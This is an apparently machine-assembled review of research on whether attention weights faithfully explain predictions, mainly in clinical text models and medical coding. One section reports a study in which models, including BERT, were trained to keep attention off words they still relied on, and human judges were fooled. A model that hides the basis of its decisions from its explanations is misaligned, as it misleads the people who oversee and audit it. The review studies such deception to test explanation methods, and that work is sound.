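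The improvement is considerable, but the paper's account of the comparison omits the number of clinicians, how often they agreed with each other, and whether they had seen the model's choices. The percentages also don't show how many of the selected variables a clinician would have rejected. About 92 per cent of the entries in these records are missing, which leaves roughly 450 values per patient. If the clinicians chose their 132 from those, they had marked about two thirds of the new model's selections and half of RETAIN's.

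In one example, staff had put a patient on a ventilator shortly before the prediction, and the patient's score on a consciousness scale had fallen from 15 to 10. The uncertainty-aware model gave both changes large contributions with little variance, as a physician would. RETAIN put weight on normal blood pressure readings, which Heo and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting. If RETAIN did base its prediction on blood pressure, its explanation was faithful, even though the comparison with clinicians counts against it.

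The charts for this patient show each measurement's contribution to the final logit, not just its attention weight. Because RETAIN's last step is linear, the logit can be divided exactly into these contributions, each the product of attention weight, embedded value and output weight. However, they don't separate out a measurement's effect on the attention weights, which are computed from the same measurements. A drop in consciousness could change the prediction by altering the weight on blood pressure, and the chart would show that effect as part of blood pressure's contribution.

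In a smaller test in the appendix that did not depend on anyone's opinion, Heo and colleagues corrupted some of the input with random noise and checked whether the attention weights, with a cut-off of 0.01, identified the noisy features. The uncertainty-aware model identified 86 per cent of them and RETAIN 59 per cent. This is better evidence than the clinicians' choices that the mechanism responds to unreliable input, although artificial noise is much easier to define than clinical doubt.

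The NeurIPS reviewers of *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) were favourable overall, with reservations. Two found the novelty limited. One of them also objected that the team had tested only RETAIN, and that irregular sampling, a major problem in health data, confounds the estimate of uncertainty. The third asked for the intuition behind "the approximately 13% error in interpretability", meaning the clinicians' variables that the model had missed. Calling this an error assumes that every disagreement with a clinician is a mistake in the explanation, but some of the 13 per cent may be variables that the model ignored.

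### Diagnosis codes and the words behind them

Much of the evidence from human judges on free text comes from automated medical coding, in which a model assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to a hospital note. The codes determine billing, and a human coder may have to search thousands of words to choose from more than 140,000 codes. Coding systems must also show the text that supports each code, so professional coders have a practical sense of what counts as evidence.

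In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) introduced CAML, a convolutional network with a separate set of attention weights for each code. For each of 100 predicted codes, they extracted the four-word phrase with the highest attention weight, along with five words of context on either side. They also extracted snippets for the same codes using three other methods. A physician who did not know which method had produced each snippet selected all those that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

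CAML's snippets were informative for 46 codes and highly informative for 22. A simpler convolutional network scored 36 and 13, and a logistic regression 41 and 18. The remaining method, which chose the phrase most similar to the code's official description, scored 48 and 20. It had a small advantage, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the roughly 12 per cent of cases in which no phrase resembled the description. Even so, its snippets satisfied the physician about as often as those chosen by CAML's attention, although a method that uses no prediction model cannot be faithful to CAML.

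The paper concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations. *An explainable CNN approach for medical codes prediction from clinical text* (Hu, Teng and colleagues, 2021) reused CAML's attention in a wider network and cited the physician's ratings as illustrating that such a network works in an explainable way, by finding the text most relevant to each code. The ratings can't support a claim about how the network works. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) was more careful, citing one argument that attention can mislead about a model's reasoning and another that its explanations are often plausible even when unfaithful.

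One physician's opinion of 100 snippets is also a small sample. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison possible. Professional coders marked the evidence for each code in 302 hospital stays, producing 3,934 passages averaging about two tokens each. A second team, told to find all the evidence and not just enough to justify the code, marked 5,563 passages in 52 of the same stays.

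The coders did not always agree on what counted as evidence. When two of them independently marked the same three charts, Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.53 for the main team and 0.24 for the other. They had often marked the same statement in different places. After discussing their differences they reached 0.97 and 0.96, so the final annotations reflect a negotiated standard. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, later compared the two teams on 331 codes both had assigned in the same notes. The "sufficient" evidence was a strict subset of the "complete" evidence in only 55 cases.

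Cheng and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines the share of highlighted tokens that coders had also marked with the share of coders' tokens that the model highlighted. CAML's attention averaged 21.4 out of 100 over three training runs. The standard deviation was 12.0 because one run did far better than the others. A newer convolutional model, EffectiveCAN, reached 36.2. Its score rose to 47.7 when a correct word counted wherever it appeared, but this also raised the risk of false matches because an abbreviation like "hr" can mean hour or heart rate.

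They also trained EffectiveCAN's attention weights directly on the coders' evidence, which raised the F1 from 36.2 to 43.0 but hardly changed the model's accuracy at assigning codes. In the tests they used to decide how much evidence to train on, agreement with coders rose from 32.0 to 36.8, while the code score went from 58.3 to 58.1. Training can therefore make a map agree more with experts without making the model better at coding.

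### Attention against feature attribution

Most of this work compared attention only with other forms of attention. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, compared it with feature attribution, using a 131-million-parameter transformer and the MDACE evidence. One of their methods, input times gradient, multiplies each token's embedding by the rate at which the output changes with it. They also proposed AttInGrad, which multiplies that score by the attention weight, so a token ranks high only if both are high. They trained each version of the model ten times from different random starting points.

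| Method | Agreement with coders (F1) | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Attention combined across all layers (rollout) | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| Attention in the final layer | 36.6 | 5.3 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.2 |
| Final-layer attention trained on coders' evidence | 42.2 | 3.7 |

Attention agreed with coders better than the gradient method did, but far less consistently. Edin and colleagues traced much of the inconsistency to tokens without letters or digits, such as brackets and line breaks. These tokens made up 32.2 per cent of the text and 5.8 per cent of the coders' evidence, yet attention often gave them some of the highest scores. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2. The team suspects that earlier layers store information about neighbouring words at these positions, and that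 the location varies between runs because nothing in training controls it. If so, a highlighted line break on an attention map may reflect a diagnosis several words away.

Training on coders' evidence improved the attention maps but hardly helped the gradient explanations. If the model had learned to use better evidence, both kinds of explanation should have improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly repaired the attention maps and did little to change the model's underlying logic.

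They also measured faithfulness by erasure, masking the highest-ranked tokens in one test and the lowest-ranked in another. AttInGrad did better than attention in both tests. Compared with the gradient methods, it did better in the first and slightly worse in the second. So attention weights contain some information about what the model uses, but on their own they were not the best available explanation by either standard.

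Newer studies mostly refine these results. Beckh and colleagues found that, with AttInGrad and a model trained on coders' evidence, the explanation contained at least one correct token in roughly 80 per cent of cases. Exact matches were much rarer. About half of the complete misses still had the right meaning. For instance, the model highlighted "obese" when the coder had marked "obesity" elsewhere. By contrast, *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) tested the high-attention tokens of CAML and two later models, found almost no matches with whole passages at any threshold, and concluded that the explanations do not align with human ones. The results differ partly because matching one token of "peptic ulcer disease" is much easier than marking the whole phrase. The 80 per cent figure is also for AttInGrad, so it is not evidence for plain attention.

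Attention remains popular in this field largely because it requires little computation. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), which proposes breaking the model's internal representations into more interpretable components, says that attention variants are the most common approach and that methods that repeatedly perturb the input require too much computation for long notes. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to explain a single note with two such methods. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) trained language models to provide supporting evidence with each code. A coder can check this evidence against the note, but the passage that justifies a code may not be the one that led the model to assign it.

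### Trust and reliance

A map could help people even if it doesn't match what they would have marked. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool. Participants saw a network's classifications of bird photographs. One group saw no explanations, and the other eight each saw a different kind. All participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. The study counted trust as justified when they expected success where the network succeeded and failure where it failed, and its measure of reliance combined the two.

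Five groups saw heat maps of important image regions, and their trust and reliance did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations. Two other methods did significantly better. One explained the decision through concepts such as stripes, and the other showed how the image would have to change to get a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

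The title of Akula and Zhu's paper is a broader claim than their experiment can support. None of the five heat-map methods displays attention weights, and the network, VGG-16, has no attention layers. They use "attention" to mean any map of important regions. They chose image classification because they considered such maps faithful there, so the study tests whether faithful heat maps help lay people. It gives a reason not to assume that an attention map would help a doctor, but no direct evidence on whether it would.

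In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, a study of medical coding, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge snippets chosen by attention and by a simpler model trained to imitate the original. A companion summary, *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022), describes the attention snippets as the more viable of the two. The system's predictions were more accurate than those of human coders, but Kim and colleagues concluded that using it still required the expertise of professional coders.

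### Is agreement evidence when the model is accurate?

All the comparisons with experts above measure plausibility, because they test the map against what a person would have marked. One could reasonably argue that agreement also suggests faithfulness, because an accurate model must be using real evidence in the note and coders know what that evidence is. If the map marks the same words, the model probably used them.

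The reply has some merit. Random scores reach an F1 of 0.4 and attention reaches 36.6, so the weights are clearly related to the medical content. Edin and colleagues found that training runs with more attention on punctuation did worse both on agreement with coders and on one of the masking tests, so low agreement can be a useful warning that something is wrong with the maps. Explanations also matched the coders' evidence much better for codes the model got right than for those it missed, as one would expect if the maps partly reflected what the model had found.

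But random highlighting is a weak baseline. Agreement with experts is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that faithful maps agree with them more often than unfaithful ones do, and Mullenbach and colleagues' text matching shows how often an unfaithful map can agree. Suppose the physician would approve snippets from a faithful map 60 per cent of the time and snippets from an unfaithful one 48 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the text matcher. Someone who began with even odds that a map was faithful should then raise that probability only to 56 per cent after one approved snippet.

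Even when a model is accurate and its attention map agrees with clinicians, the map can fail to show the evidence the model used. Hospital notes repeat information, so a model can use one mention of hypertension while the map marks another. A model can also be accurate for the wrong reasons, like the hypothetical sepsis model that recognised a form. Edin and colleagues' ten training runs provide more direct evidence. The model's score for assigning codes varied by only 0.3 points between runs, while agreement with coders varied by 5.3 for its attention maps and 1.2 for the gradient explanations. This suggests that the attention maps changed much more than the evidence the model used.

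The reply also fails when the model suggests a wrong code, which is when a clinician would most need it. Coders mark no evidence for a diagnosis the patient does not have, so there is nothing to compare the map with, and the MDACE scores cover only codes that apply to the patient. Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could persuade a coder to accept an incorrect suggestion, but no agreement score in these studies measures how often that happens.

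## Experiments that replace, remove or manipulate attention

Agreement with experts does not show whether a model used the words highlighted on its attention map, so from 2019 several groups tested this by manipulating attention. They shuffled the weights, set the largest ones to zero or trained models to produce misleading ones, and checked what happened to the predictions. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. Of the texts in these experiments, the summaries are the most similar to the clinical notes for which Hossain and colleagues proposed uncertainty-weighted attention.

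### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. In their diabetes task, a model predicts whether a discharge summary carries a diagnosis code for diabetes. In their anaemia task, every patient has anaemia, and the model predicts whether it is chronic or acute. The summaries average 1,858 tokens in the diabetes task and 2,188 in the anaemia task.

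The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, carries information from token to token, and produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model bases its prediction on that average. The model reached an F1 of 0.79 on diabetes and 0.92 on anaemia.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of each token's importance, the gradient computed with the attention weights held fixed and the change in the prediction when the token was left out. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged 0.47 for summaries the model classed as negative for diabetes and 0.38 for those it classed as positive. For the two kinds of anaemia it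 was 0.42 and 0.43, and leaving tokens out gave almost the same figures. A τ of 0.38 means the two measures put about 69 per cent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The attention weights were loosely related to importance. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the rank correlation (τ) between attention weights and gradients rose to 0.68 on diabetes and 0.81 on anaemia. Both models used the same kind of attention layer, but the recurrent network had already mixed information from different words into the vectors beneath it.

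One weakness of τ is that most of the roughly 2,000 tokens in a summary are irrelevant, and their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

Next they shuffled each text's attention weights among its tokens 100 times, kept the rest of the model unchanged and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was small in many texts, even when one token had held most of the weight. They also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste", while an adversarial map highlighted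 "was" and gave the same prediction. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. In many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

Diabetes was a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. The search did find such weights when the model predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens are almost decisive for a positive prediction. This is the best evidence in their paper that clinical attention maps are faithful, but it applies only to positive predictions.

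### Removing the highest weights

If attention weights rank inputs by importance, the inputs that the decision depends on should be near the top. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by setting attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to one, and rerunning the last layer. They tested the importance of the hidden states that enter the attention layer, not of the original words. This makes the test easier to pass, because it ignores any mixing of words earlier in the model. Their texts were product, film and business reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten possible classes.

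Removing the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights reflect importance. Yet in the recurrent version of the main model, removing the highest weight left the decision unchanged in about 86 to 91 per cent of texts. That model's last attention layer weights whole sentences, often ten or fewer, so the top-ranked sentence is a sizeable part of the text.

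They then removed weights from the highest-ranked down until the decision changed. For comparison, they also removed them in random order, by the output's gradient with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention order needed fewer removals than the random order but often far more than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences, texts where the gradient order changed the decision sooner than the attention order outnumbered the opposite cases by at least 1.6 to 1. In some recurrent models, the decision did not change until most of the hidden states had been removed.

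In models with no mixing before the attention layer, far fewer removals were enough, and ordering them by attention weight worked about as well as ordering them by gradient, or better. Ordering them by the product of gradient and weight was often the most efficient.

### The reply: change the whole model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their experiments with altered attention weights. They reran the diabetes and anaemia tasks, among others, and added four tests.

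"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the model needed attention at all, by fixing all the weights to be equal and retraining it. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, but by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. The paper dropped the news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had used both, so part of their evidence came from tasks where the weights could hardly have mattered.

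In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared their attention maps. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the maps already varied a good deal between training runs, so the adversarial maps that Jain and Wallace had found for this class were less remarkable than they seemed. This variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to show such a map to a doctor, since retraining the same model could produce a different one.

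The third test imposed the attention weights from a trained LSTM on a simpler model that processes each word on its own. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help the simpler model.

| F1 on the MIMIC tasks | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| LSTM trained to have a different map | 0.775 | 0.942 |
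| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple model, and on diabetes they helped more than the weights it learned for itself, so they clearly contain information about which words indicate diabetes. However, the test measures how useful the weights are to a second model. An LSTM could put high weight on "insulin", which would help any model, while its own prediction came mostly from something else. The table suggests how, since most of the LSTM's gain over the simplest model did not depend on the weights that a map would show. With equal weights, replacing the word-by-word model with the LSTM raises the diabetes score from 0.404 to 0.706, and learned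 attention adds only another 0.069.

The fourth test was their main reply. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to match the original's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's, using the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

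Here TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far their attention weights diverge, and β sets how much that divergence counts.

On diabetes, one such model matched the original F1 of 0.775 with an average divergence of 0.409 between the maps, and on anaemia another scored 0.942 with a divergence of 0.481. Increasing the divergence of the diabetes maps to 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690, and it fell to 0.645 when the maps barely overlapped. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the per-text method considerably exaggerates how easily one can manipulate attention, though most of their own curves still support the claim that it is easy. Positive diabetes predictions were the hardest to preserve while changing the map, as one would expect from Jain and Wallace's results.

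The adversarial weights, taken from models with a larger divergence than those two, worked poorly when used to guide the word-by-word model on diabetes. On anaemia they scored 0.932, against 0.931 for the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the smaller divergence on anaemia, but two clearly different maps still did equally well on their usefulness test.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

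Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose in advance the words that a model should appear to ignore. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\beta\log(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the share of attention on the forbidden words. With half the attention on them the penalty is 0.69β, and with 99 per cent it is 4.6β. Training therefore rewards a model for moving attention elsewhere, but it still has to predict correctly.

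In one task the model had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. An LSTM put 50.3 per cent of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". After training with the penalty, that share fell to 0.08 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A model trained without the gender words reached only 93.3 per cent accuracy, so the penalised model must still have been using those words.

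The clearest case involved BERT, a transformer. Each text was a sentence from a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the model had to classify the review as favourable or unfavourable. Its accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the review and 50.4 per cent, about chance, without it. The penalty cut the largest share of attention that any head gave to the review from 96.2 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent, but accuracy was still 90.7 per cent. Anyone checking the attention map head by head would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the review.

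Pruthi and colleagues traced how their simpler models used the forbidden words while giving them little attention. The LSTM moved the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. A model that inferred gender from biographies still got over 99 per cent right when they set its attention on pronouns to zero after training. A model that couldn't move information this way increased the magnitude of the forbidden words' embeddings, so the words still had an effect despite their tiny attention weights. They didn't identify the mechanism in BERT, where they had blocked the exchange of information between the forbidden words and the rest.

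They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66 per cent of the examples with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured the model's reasons, giving the manipulated ones 2.67 out of 4, slightly below the originals' 3.00. Maps produced by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because they often concentrated on a single uninformative word. The sample was small, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

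Unlike ordinary clinical models, these models were trained directly to mislead. The results show how far a map can depart from what a model uses, but they do not measure how often this happens by accident.

### Must an explanation be the only one?

Jain and Wallace's dispute with Wiegreffe and Pinter is partly about logic. Jain and Wallace argue that if a different attention map gives the same prediction, nobody can say that the original map caused the model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers an explanation but not the only possible one, and that finding another doesn't make the first false.

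Some arithmetic, which neither paper sets out, clarifies what is at stake. In the LSTM models each hidden state $h_t$ contributes a score $s_t$ for or against the answer "yes", and the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Bigr)$$

where σ converts the sum into a probability. Imagine a note with three tokens, where "diabetes" has a score of 6 and the other two have −2. If "diabetes" has half the attention, the sum is 2 and the probability is 0.88. No other weight on "diabetes" gives this sum, so the map is essentially forced. Now take a note in which all three scores are −2. The sum is −2 and the probability is 0.12 whatever the weights are. This reproduces the pattern in the diabetes task. In a long note with many different scores, a vast number of weightings give the same sum, as Wiegreffe and Pinter also observe: a typical film review in their data has 179 weights and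 only one output.

The existence of alternatives is therefore weak evidence against a map, since it results partly from having many words and one answer. But it does count against certain uses of the map. In the second note above, a dark patch over any word would falsely suggest that the word mattered more than the others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights separately from the model that computed them. The parameters that produce the weights were learned together with all the others, so a model with altered weights is not quite the model that was trained. Whether this matters depends on the claim. To test whether a particular prediction depended on its attention weights, one has to change those weights and keep the rest fixed, but finding out whether a working model could have given the same answers with other maps requires training one.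 Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report the stricter view of Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all, because in a deep network one cannot change attention and keep every other variable constant. This seems too strong for a single attention layer at the end of a model, since Jain and Wallace did keep the hidden states fixed. In a transformer, however, changing one layer's weights alters everything computed after it.

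Defenders of uncertainty-weighted attention cannot easily object to tests that detach attention weights from the parameters they were trained with, because their own method runs the model that way. It changes a trained model's attention weights using a formula that played no part in training, and leaves the other parameters as they were.

### Why not use feature attribution?

Bastings and Filippova asked why people use attention to explain predictions at all. Most studies in the debate try to identify which input words mattered to a prediction, implicitly for the benefit of the model's developer. Feature attribution does this more directly. It usually takes into account the whole path from the input embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step, at which the vectors may already mix several words. A basic gradient is also easy to compute, needing one forward pass,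 one backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also point out that researchers often judge attention by how well it matches gradients, which raises the question of why they don't use gradients instead.

The best defence of attention begins with the weaknesses of the attribution methods it is compared with. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. If the methods disagree, none of them can be the standard for judging attention. This weakens the first of Jain and Wallace's tests, but not the ones that altered the attention weights. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), lists further problems. Deleting words can create texts unlike anything in the training data, some gradient scores change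 when the input is shifted by a constant even though the prediction stays the same, and attribution can require a great deal of computation for models with billions of parameters.

Attention may also suit other purposes. Bastings and Filippova themselves cite work in which attention trained on human judgements helped people finish a task faster, and they consider the role of attention inside a model a proper subject of research. Uncertainty-weighted attention changes the attention weights, so a developer who wants to know whether the penalty has taken effect also has to compare the maps with and without it.

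That is a good case for studying attention, but a much weaker one for giving the map to a clinician as the model's reasons, because the flaws of attribution do not make attention more faithful. Saving computation is not a strong argument either, since a hospital that can run the model ten times with noise can also compute a gradient. *UAT-LITE* reports that ten noisy runs on a BERT-sized model take 22.7 times as long as one ordinary run, 1,427 milliseconds against 63 for a batch of texts.

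### From recurrent models to transformers

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent models with a single attention layer that produces the final summary of the text, whereas current clinical language models are transformers with many layers and heads. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention, in which tokens draw on each other, might behave differently, and Jain and Wallace limited their firmest conclusions to recurrent networks. Bastings and Filippova also mention an objection by Vashishth and colleagues that attention matters little for classifying a single text. Machine translation, by contrast, gets substantially worse when all the attention weights are equal.

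The BERT experiments of Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a transformer can use a word without its attention maps showing it, at least as well as an LSTM can. On the review task, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 per cent when its attention was forced elsewhere, but BERT's hardly changed. The masking tests that Edin and colleagues ran on a medical coding transformer support the same conclusion, but less strongly.

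*UAT-LITE* (2026) altered the attention of trained transformers and recorded the results, though not as a test of faithfulness. On MNLI, its default version scored 71.0 per cent, compared with 71.6 for the ordinary model and 70.9 for dropout alone, so rescaling the attention logits made almost no difference to accuracy beyond the effect of dropout. However, the key-only version sharply reduced accuracy on SQuAD 2.0. Transformers evidently depend on some features of their attention patterns more than others.

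The paper also reports results on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that infer "the first sentence implies the second" from overlapping words or structure. On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, *UAT-LITE* raised accuracy in one category from 34.3 to 55.8 per cent, while dropout alone reached 41.6. The team suggests that uncertainty weighting makes the model rely less on misleading evidence.

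A simpler explanation is that most of the gain on the difficult pairs came from the model answering "no" more often. Accuracy over the whole category rose only from 47.5 to 48.1 per cent. In half of the HANS pairs the first sentence does imply the second, and for the overall figure to change so little, accuracy on those must have dropped from about 61 to 40 per cent. Temperature scaling, which leaves attention unchanged, also raised accuracy on the difficult pairs, from 34.3 to 38.2 per cent. This is probably because MNLI models choose among three answers and HANS has two, so the scoring adds the probabilities of "contradiction" and "neither". Any method that makes the model less confident will tend to increase that sum.

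### How to test uncertainty-weighted attention

Researchers could run all these tests on uncertainty-weighted attention with existing data. The diabetes and anaemia tasks would suit this because earlier results are available for comparison. Hossain and colleagues did not evaluate on MIMIC-III, which requires credentialed access, but their released code includes an adapter for it. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the summaries would need either a model that accepts longer input or a fixed rule for dividing them.

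The preparation matters as much as the tests. The team would have to decide beforehand which map it is testing, for instance the last layer's attention from the classification token (the position from which BERT makes its decision), averaged over heads and runs. It would estimate token uncertainty in a separate set of runs and do so twice, to check that the values repeat. Then it would run each summary in four conditions with identical dropout noise:

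1. Set λ to zero, so that the model has the noise but no penalty.
2. Apply the penalty with each token's own uncertainty.
3. Shuffle the uncertainty values among the tokens of the summary, keep that assignment for all the runs, and apply the same penalty. Repeat with, say, 100 different shuffles.
4. Give every token the summary's average uncertainty.

Shuffling preserves the size and spread of the values and removes only their link to particular tokens. If the second condition gives no better calibration or explanations than the third, matching the uncertainty values to their tokens has not helped. The fourth condition tests the effect of a uniform change of the same average strength, which should change nothing under the subtractive formula and soften all the attention under the multiplicative one.

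For Jain and Wallace's correlation test, the team would compare each condition's attention map with gradients and leave-one-out scores from the same condition. They could report agreement on the top 20 or 50 tokens as well as τ, so that irrelevant words do not dominate. To repeat the shuffling test, they would permute the penalised weights one layer at a time and let the later layers recompute. They should report positive and negative predictions separately, given the diabetes results. For the adversarial search, they would look for the weights that differ most from the original ones while keeping the predicted probability within 0.01 of its original value.

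Serrano and Smith's test needs two versions. In the first, the team removes tokens in the order given by the penalised map until the decision changes, then compares the number removed with the number needed when the order comes from the unpenalised map, the gradient or chance. The second tests Hossain and colleagues' claim that the method reduces the influence of speculative cues. A phrase like "possible viral infection" could get paler on the map and still have the same influence on the answer, so the team measures how far masking each token moves the probability, with and without the penalty. If the claim is right, the penalty should reduce the influence of the most uncertain tokens more than that of the others, and more than it does with shuffled uncertainty values.

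Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests carry over with few changes. The team would:

- fix the attention weights to be equal and retrain, to see whether the task needs learned attention
- train eight models from different starting values and check whether the penalty changes the maps more than retraining does
- impose the maps from each condition on a word-by-word model
- train an adversarial model with the penalty switched on, and see how far its maps can diverge while its predictions stay the same.

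One could apply the test of Pruthi and colleagues by planting a clue, such as a printed heading that appears only on the summaries of diabetic patients, training the model to keep its attention off the clue, and checking whether uncertainty weighting reveals it. The formula that subtracts the penalty almost certainly would not reveal it, because it can multiply a weight by at most $e^{\lambda(U_{\max}-U_j)}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the highest uncertainty in the text. With λ at 0.5 and uncertainties that differ by no more than 0.2, no weight can grow by more than about 10.5 per cent, so a heading with 0.01 per cent of the attention would remain invisible.

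Neither of the two papers that define the method reports these faithfulness tests. *UAT-LITE* shows one attention picture, for a negated sentence, with the caveat "We do not treat attention as a faithful explanation mechanism". It does test a version of the first condition, dropout without the penalty, but only for calibration, and the results conflict. Averaged over three benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.096 for the full method and 0.116 for dropout at the same rates without the penalty. However, another dropout baseline, with ten runs, averaged 0.089 and also did better than the full method on each benchmark.

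Its list of analyses also lacks the shuffled control. The closest test rescaled the embeddings, which incidentally scrambled the ranking of tokens by uncertainty almost as thoroughly as a shuffle would. Compared with the original scale, calibration error fell in four of the six rescaled settings and rose in two. If good calibration depended on the ranking, one would expect it to worsen more consistently. But rescaling also disturbs the model itself, and only a proper shuffle would separate that effect from the effect of scrambling the ranking.

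## How transformers move information, and why a weight is not an influence

Pruthi and colleagues trained a BERT model that classified film reviews accurately even though its heads gave the reviews almost no attention. They did not find out how it did this. The transformer's design allows several explanations. An attention weight is one factor in one step of a calculation that runs through many layers, and an attention map leaves out the other factors.

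### The vector behind the weight

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector and adds up the results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. The function $f$ turns it into a value vector and then converts that back to the model's full width. A map shows only $\alpha_{ij}$. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole product, $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$.

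Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the separator token that BERT puts at the end of a text, 0.2 to "fever" and 0.1 to "the". If the tokens' transformed vectors have lengths 0.5, 5 and 2, multiplying them by the weights gives vectors of length 0.35, 1.0 and 0.2. The attention map is darkest over the separator, but "fever" contributes almost three times as much as the separator does.

BERT behaves much like this. In 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator, the classification token, full stops and commas received very large weights, as earlier studies had found, but generally contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, so the two factors largely cancelled out, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Cancellation therefore mainly affects special tokens and punctuation, although the vectors of ordinary words also differ in length.

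The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), but frequency had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). Uncertainty weighting is supposed to reduce the influence of unfamiliar words by changing their weights, but BERT already tends to increase their influence through longer vectors. An attention map could therefore show the same weight for a rare drug name as for "the", even if the drug name contributes far more.

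Vector length is also an incomplete measure of influence, since two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the answer. But it seems to be better than weight alone. When Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German–English translation model to match words between the two languages, the best layer had an error rate of 29.8 per cent with weights alone and 25.0 per cent with vector lengths.

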